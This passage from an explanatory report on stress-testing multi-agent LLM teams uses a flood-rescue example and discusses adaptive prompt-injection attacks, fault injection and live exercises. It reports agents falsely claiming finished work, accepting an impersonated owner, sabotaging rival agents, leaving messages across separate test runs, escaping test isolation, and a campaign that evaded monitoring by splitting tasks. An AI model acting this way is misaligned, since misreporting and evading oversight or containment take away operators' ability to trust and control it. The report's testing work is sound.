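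Scoring a defence takes more than one measure, because a useless defence can score perfectly on one of them. In the next table, each defence faces 100 tests in which a family calls for help. Each test is run twice, once clean and once under attack, when someone also sends false reports from elsewhere. The figures are invented, and every test that succeeds under attack also succeeds in the clean run.

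| Defence | Clean runs that succeed | Attacked runs that succeed | Clean successes retained | Runs with a misdirected vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 40 | 42% | 60 |
| A drone checks each report | 90 | 81 | 90% | 5 |
| The team rejects every public report | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

Rejecting every report retains all the clean successes because there are so few of them. It saves only the ten families that a drone happened to fly over. Comparing each defence with the clean runs of the *undefended* team, 95 of which succeeded, corrects this. The three defences then score 42%, 85% and 11%.

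Xu and colleagues' attacks succeeded least often in customer relations, but the teams there also completed fewer than half of their legitimate tasks. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the team couldn't complete the task, rather than because it detected the danger.

### Nine runs instead of 81

To find compound failures, testers have to vary several factors together. With four factors at three levels each, trying every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs, or 1,620 if they repeat each one 20 times. Nine well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of levels from any two factors.

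| Run | Blackout | Fake drones | Message traffic | Drones out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| 2 | None | 2 | Double | 1 |
| 3 | None | 4 | Triple | 3 |
| 4 | 5 min | 0 | Double | 3 |
| 5 | 5 min | 2 | Triple | 0 |
| 6 | 5 min | 4 | Normal | 1 |
| 7 | 15 min | 0 | Triple | 1 |
| 8 | 15 min | 2 | Normal | 3 |
| 9 | 15 min | 4 | Double | 0 |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 in total. Each run covers six combinations, so nine runs is the minimum needed to cover all 54, with each covered exactly once.

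The runs can still miss a failure that requires three factors together. Suppose the coordinator admits four fake drones during a 15-minute blackout, and one of them reports people at a school. When the link returns, the real drones send messages disputing the report. With double traffic, those messages arrive before Vehicle B leaves, but with triple traffic they stay in the queue until after it has left. Run 9 is the only run with both a 15-minute blackout and four fake drones, and it has double traffic, so the team passes.

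The nine runs contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels, so they catch only about a third of the failures that depend on three levels together. Covering all 108 takes 27 runs, a third of the full set. This may be enough, because most failures need no more than three input events, according to the lecture slides *Programming Distributed Systems* (Bieniusa, 2019). But the slides cover distributed systems in general, and an attacker looking for a rare combination of four may find one.

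Combined stress tests don't always reveal more than separate ones. In Gupta's tests, an agent's success rate fell from 97% to 91% when its tools had faults, to 88% when the instructions were reworded, and to 84% with both. The combined loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses, so separate tests would have predicted it quite well. The study used two older models and only 20 tasks.

### What 100 runs without a failure show

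The rule of three is a shortcut for the calculation applied to SentinelAgent's 30 blocked attacks. After n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A team that completes 100 runs without a failure could therefore still fail about 3% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
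| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the team fails once in 100 runs, the limit rises to about 4.7%. The scenario card's "None" in 100 runs is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. To be confident that the team wrongly closes an incident less than once in 1,000 such emergencies, the rescue service needs about 3,000 runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

The rule applies only to the situations that the runs represent. A hundred runs of one blackout on one map provide little evidence about other blackouts, and repeating a run with the same random numbers may add no information.

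### Ways to find the bad cases

*Hand-written scenarios* depend on someone who understands the system. They can work very well, as with Jepsen, a tool that tests databases by crashing machines and cutting network links while it reads and writes data. But Alvaro and Tymon wrote in 2017 that they knew of no reported bug found with Jepsen by anyone except its inventor, Kyle Kingsbury. Experts like him are scarce, their understanding of the system goes out of date, and they test only what they think of.

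*Random faults* can be chosen without an expert and can expose problems that nobody imagined. Injecting them is one way to do chaos engineering, which companies often run on systems that customers are using. But random choice is poor at finding combinations. If a failure needs three particular faults out of 100, a test that injects three at random has about a one in 160,000 chance of picking them.

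*Coverage-guided fuzzing* automatically varies a test and builds further tests from the variations that make the system do something new. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to LLM teams. FLARE first has a language model read a program's code and write down what each agent should do, when it should speak, and how the work should end. It then varies the agents' models, the randomness of their output and, where the program allows it, the order in which the agents are listed. One language model searches the logs for departures from the expected behaviour, and another checks its findings.

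In 16 open-source applications, Flare found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, plus five crashes. Three conventional fuzzers found only crashes. But 41 of the 56 failures concerned an agent's own task or tools. For example, an agent told to study property listings in Rome studied those in Milan instead. The other 15 concerned the order in which agents spoke or the way the work ended. One application got stuck in a loop because the last agent needed a second turn to end the job, but the settings did not let any agent speak twice in a row.

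The total also depends on which model runs Flare. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, the number of reported failures rose from 56 to 67. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to better reasoning, but some of the additional findings could be mistakes. The applications were small, with 80 to 550 lines of code. Flare also neither altered messages between agents nor simulated an attacker. It exercised about 97% of the valid sequences of agents, but that coverage doesn't show how the agents would handle a forged confirmation from Vehicle A, which would follow a valid sequence.

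*Lineage-driven fault injection* starts from a success and works backwards through everything it depended on. Suppose Vehicle A reached the mill because Drone 4 reported it and Drone 2 relayed the report. The testers repeat the run without Drone 2. If the vehicle doesn't arrive, they have found a failure. If Drone 3 relays the report instead, the next test removes both relays. Each test either exposes a failure or rules out many later tests.

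At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues applied this method to the request that loads the application and its first list of videos. Testing every combination of possible failures would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. They needed just under 200 to cover the possibilities the method selected as relevant, and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required a combination of faults. They call these results preliminary.

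The method assumes that a system that has survived a fault once will survive it again, although Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that timing can change the result. It can also find only the dependencies in its records, so it would miss that two radios share a mast if the log lists them separately. Because it searches for ways to remove what a success needs, it is less suited to testing lies, which add something to the record.

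*Model checking* searches every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, added faults to such a model automatically. They distinguish a system that *might* recover from a fault, because at least one possible course of events leads back to correct operation, from one that *will* recover, because every course does. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary testing, because a few runs that recover show only that recovery is possible.

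Their example had a sender that repeats one bit of data until the receiver acknowledges it. They made the receiver acknowledge data that had never arrived, as if Vehicle A had confirmed a rescue that had not taken place. The sender then stopped sending, and the model checker showed that the protocol could not recover. The evidence is a single fault in a toy protocol, and the result holds only for the model, which may differ from the real software. The number of joint states also grows very quickly as agents are added. Eleven agents with 20 states each have about 200 trillion, although model checkers can often avoid examining them one by one. Alvaro and Tymon add that checking each part separately doesn't prove that the whole tolerates faults, since the mistake may lie in how the parts fit together.

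*Searching for the agents that matter most* helps when there are too many groups of compromised agents to test. Xu and colleagues estimated how much compromising each agent raises an attack's chance of success, averaged over different groups of other compromised agents. A few agents accounted for most of the effect, and which ones depended on the task. An agent that looked up transactions was critical in payments but hardly mattered elsewhere. Two agents that were both important didn't always make a more dangerous pair.

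A defender can use such a ranking to decide where to add checks, but each kind of task should have its own ranking. A ranking may become outdated when an agent's role or the checks around it change. The study covers only simulated hierarchies, and in the larger ones the researchers had to estimate the ranking from a sample of groups.

The rescue team could start with hand-written scenarios for its known dangers, then trace dependencies to find combinations of lost messages that nobody had listed. Tracing would take little extra work because the team's logs already need to record who relayed what. Model checking is worth the effort for a small, critical part of the system, such as the handover of a task. People, or a program that plays the attacker, will still need to invent the false reports.

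### An attacker who tries again

A fixed list of attacks, like the one used on SentinelAgent, is a poor test of how a system handles an attacker who adapts. Imani and Lan argue that teams facing such attackers can't establish their safety under fixed assumptions about the attacker, because each side adapts to the other.

Xu and colleagues' results show that a fixed list can mislead. Against teams running on Claude Opus 4.7, four earlier methods succeeded in at most 1% of cases on average. MAStrike, which revises each failed attack after identifying what blocked it, succeeded in 61.8%. An owner who had tried only the earlier methods would have thought the team nearly safe. Revision alone can't explain the difference, because one of the earlier methods also revised its attacks and never succeeded. It is unclear how much of the difference came from choosing better targets and how much from coordinating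 the compromised agents.

The attacks that MAStrike tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 also succeeded in 55.6% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 51.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a similar team and then need only a few attempts against the real one.

An adaptive test needs a limit on the number of attempts, and the testers should report how the chance of at least one success grows as attempts increase. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one. An attacker who learns from failures should do better than that. When the owner fixes a weakness, the red team should repeat the old attacks and also develop new ones against the fixed version, because a fix that blocks one forged message may not block a slightly different one.

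The people who built the defence should take part in these attacks, since they already know the code and where it is weakest. But they shouldn't be the only attackers. A builder who assumed that nobody could steal a drone's key probably won't test a stolen key, so the same mistake can weaken both the defence and the test. Builders may also choose attacks that their defence can handle, even without meaning to. SentinelAgent's tests, which its own developer wrote, had this weakness.

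Outsiders cost more and may waste days on things the builders could explain in an hour. The rescue service could give them the design documents at the start and pay a bonus for each failure that somebody else can reproduce. It should also set the pass and fail thresholds before the outsiders begin, so the builders can't decide afterwards that a successful attack was unrealistic.

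## How far do test results predict behaviour in deployment?

Tests are much better at showing which failures can happen in deployment than how often they will happen. If a coordinator admits four fake drones in a test, the weakness is real, but how often anyone exploits it depends on the floods, attackers and operators, which a test rarely matches. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, argue that most evaluations before a model's release give little evidence of how often bad behaviour will occur, because they cover too few situations, the situations aren't typical, and models can generally recognise them as tests.

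### Simulations, copies, live exercises and incident records

The rescue service can learn about its team from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How failure rates change with one factor, over thousands of runs | The effect of anything its authors left out |
| Copy of the real system | How the actual software and models respond to a fault | Real radio conditions, and the effect of outside services that the copy lacks |
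| Live exercise | How equipment, software and people work together | Rare failures, and failures too dangerous to cause |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong in service | How often it goes wrong, because nobody records the uneventful days |

A test copy of a coordination system has to include the software around the model. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in one agent program and 53.45 in another. A rescue service could get a misleading result if it tested the coordinator's model in a different program from the one used in deployment.

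Testers can make a test copy of a system more realistic by feeding it recorded traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI team removed an old model's replies from real conversations and had a new model write its own. OpenAI can then check the forecasts against real conversations after release. When the rate of a type of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. But the team says agents that use tools are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other things outside the conversation.

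Suppose a rescue service tests a new version of its coordinator by replaying the messages from the last flood. The old version sent Vehicle A to the mill, but the new one sends it to the school. The recording still contains Vehicle A's messages from the mill, so from that point the service needs a simulator to supply the messages.

Incident records often contain errors. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 reports of incidents involving LLM agents with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, and the sources contradicted two others. They then built 108 offline copies of incidents, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the reported cause. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. This is good evidence that many of the reported causes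 can produce the harm. However, the percentages aren't failure rates for normal use, because every run began with the hazard in place.

The same records suggest that red teams and ordinary use produce different failures. Of 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products did involve one. An owner who tests only for forged messages could miss an ordinary hazard, such as a test program that wipes the live incident map because both use the same database. However, the records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A successful Sybil attack may look like a run of honest mistakes, so the true share of harmful incidents that involved an attacker could be higher.

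### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a live exercise. They gave six LLM agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and permission to run commands, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

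The researchers tried four ways to draw agents into a loop. In the first, an agent called Ash watched its files for about three minutes, saw no further changes and stopped. In the last, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The two agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time they designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

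The instruction fixed b, the average number of replies to each message, at 1, so the conversation had no natural end. The exchange used few tokens, under 7,000 a day.

Agents also reported work as finished when it wasn't. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. In Wang and colleagues' copies of incidents, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. In the rescue team, a false report like this would carry a valid signature and could do the same harm as a forged confirmation.

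In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrator access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a shorter study might have concluded that Ash could resist impersonation.

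Two agents, Doug and Mira, also made each other more careful. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira carried out the same request. Their owner then reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work. Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

Such agreement can also rest on a shared mistake. In a separate test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it, and each treated the other's refusal as support for its own. But they had checked the claim by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer.

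Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. An attack that worked once in five attempts would look the same in their study as one that worked once in 500. The Microsoft study of a larger network has the same limitation. Shapira and colleagues' results also do not show which model is safer, because the agents running on Kimi K2.5 and the two running on Claude mostly faced different attacks. The endless conversation, the false deletion and the impersonation all involved Kimi K2.5 agents, while the cautious policy came from the Claude agents.

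### Teams of identical agents

Controlled experiments can provide the missing counts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments by the company's red team, most of them with groups of agents running on the same Claude model.

In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Each agent had its own machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game by opening pull requests, which took effect only when merged into the shared code. As teams grew, the share of pull requests that were merged fell, most steeply with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged.

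Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of agents that could interfere with each other, and a team of 80 contains 3,160, so a test of a small team is a poor predictor of how a large one will behave.

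Identical agents also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. That was harmless, but in another experiment, agents managing job queues flooded a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

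Anthropic doesn't report how typical that run was. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and developers. This expectation is less reassuring for the eight rescue drones, because they all run the same software.

Two further experiments tested whether agents trust the right sources. In the first, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make decisions such as choosing a route. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the lying increased, accuracy on the routes fell to 62% with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5.

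In the second, groups of four agents discussed a choice and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent that knew all the facts was right almost every time. Telling agents to be more sceptical might help them with the lying scout, but like the instructions to stand firm discussed earlier, it would probably also have a drawback, in this case more votes for the wrong option.

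Anthropic also gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Agents on every model sabotaged their rivals, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly killing competing programs. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in, so a test that stopped at the lockout would have recorded the wrong outcome.

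### What tests of single agents missed

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) examines what three recent incidents show about existing safety methods. In one, a hacking group got past the developer's monitoring by splitting an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. In another, agents reasoned that they should continue an attack because their peers were doing it, a tendency that a test with one agent can't reveal.

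In the incidents, agents in supposedly separate test runs also found ways to leave each other messages. Few published tests look for this. Developers describe their safety tests in documents called system cards. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in them were Vending-Bench Arena, a business competition between agents, and some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anderson describes some of his claims as speculative. In the case where agents followed their peers, the developer had turned off its monitoring and used models that refused fewer requests. The agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat. So although the review shows that developers had hardly tested groups of agents, it can't show that such tests would have predicted the incidents.

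Wang and colleagues reproduced the start of one incident offline. They put 70 agents in separate containers and left half unable to finish their task, because each one's decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents asked for their key there, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

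None of the agents that held keys opened the board, so the test reproduced the requests for help but no cooperation. The 35 agents also read each other's posts, so their behaviour is weaker evidence than 35 independent trials.

### Isolation and stopping

In 2026, AI agents in some evaluations reached real systems outside the test, in several cases through the kind of misconfigured boundary that *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes. Anyone running a stress test therefore needs to verify that it is isolated and have a procedure for stopping it.

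*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study, recommends treating agents with hacking skills as hostile programs and mapping every component they can reach, including shared caches and logging systems. It also recommends several barriers instead of one. An instruction is a poor barrier, since 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted on the board after Wang and colleagues added a rule against messaging other workers.

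For the rescue team, the testers could issue exercise keys that the real vehicles reject, and keep the test map on a separate network. Before the first run and after any change to the network, they should try to send a harmless message from every component to an outside address and confirm that none arrives.

The stop procedure should name who may stop the test and what would make them do so, such as a real emergency call or a message that leaves the test network. It can't depend on a channel that the test disrupts. A stop order sent by radio won't reach the drones during a jamming test, so each drone also needs a timer that ends the exercise and sends the drone home.

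Stopping the agents may not stop what they have started. During one attempt to create a loop, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition. Testers should rehearse stopping the agents before injecting any faults, and check afterwards that no background job, stored order or false map entry remains.

### Differences between an exercise and a flood

Simulated radios and sensors usually work better than real ones. The drone simulator discussed earlier, for example, gave every drone its exact position. A simulated radio may also lose messages at random, without the long gaps that hills and jammers cause. Recordings from flights through the valley would make the simulation more realistic, but recordings from a dry day may mislead, because floodwater reflects radio signals and rain can obscure a camera's view. Tests often simplify the attackers too, since a fixed list of attacks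 doesn't reproduce the persistence of the researchers who impersonated Ash's owner.

Short runs miss rare failures. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 hours of operation for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once in 100 hours. Other failures take time to build up, such as those caused by memory slowly filling with old reports. Testers can run a simulator faster than real time, but in a live exercise they can't speed up how batteries drain or operators tire.

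Results also go out of date when a new model is released. Wang and colleagues reran their copied incidents with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 63 copies that gave a usable result, Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. In another 30 copies, a safety filter returned empty replies, so those runs don't count as passes.

Some results from testing an old model should still apply to a new one. Across all the copies, differences between the scenarios accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models for 2%. A dangerous arrangement, such as a test program with access to the live database, is therefore likely to remain dangerous when the model changes. The models in Anthropic's experiments differed much more, perhaps because those tasks depended on how agents dealt with each other. Owners should keep their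 scenarios and rerun them for each new model. Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning theirs at $0.54 to $47 per model.

The operators may behave differently too. In an exercise, they know that something will go wrong and are probably rested, whereas in a real flood they may have been answering calls for fourteen hours. An unannounced exercise would be more realistic, but an operator who thought it was a real emergency might call out a real ambulance.

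People who run agents can also misread what they see. Before the deliberate loop tests in *Agents of Chaos*, the agents' owner thought two of them were stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. A scripted test would probably not have included that mistake.

### Testing live systems

The strongest argument for testing a live system is that only it contains every dependency, including those nobody has listed. A copy lacks the links its builders forgot, such as those between traffic signals, remote assistants and congested streets in the San Francisco power cut. Failures will also happen whether or not anyone tests for them, and a test lets operators choose the conditions. The rescue service can switch off its main radio on a dry morning, with extra staff on duty, instead of finding out during a flood whether the spare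 works.

The strongest argument against live testing is that it endangers people who never agreed to take part, and some of the harm can't be undone. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that many agent behaviours are difficult to probe safely in live clinical settings. Even a test on separate machines can reach other people through ordinary channels such as email. In a later experiment with the agent Ash, a researcher posing as its owner persuaded it to email an invented accusation to its contacts, and several recipients wrote to the researcher within minutes. A false sighting spread this way could send a real ambulance to an empty school.

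Live exercises are also too few to establish a failure rate. After five successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Attacks are better tested on a copy of the system, which can receive the same forged messages without endangering anyone. The case for live testing is stronger for power cuts, radio failures and staffing, because a copy reproduces these badly and the owner can restore most of them quickly. The rescue service could therefore send forged confirmations only to the copy, and switch off the real radio mast on a dry day, with the spare ready and the emergency telephone line left alone.
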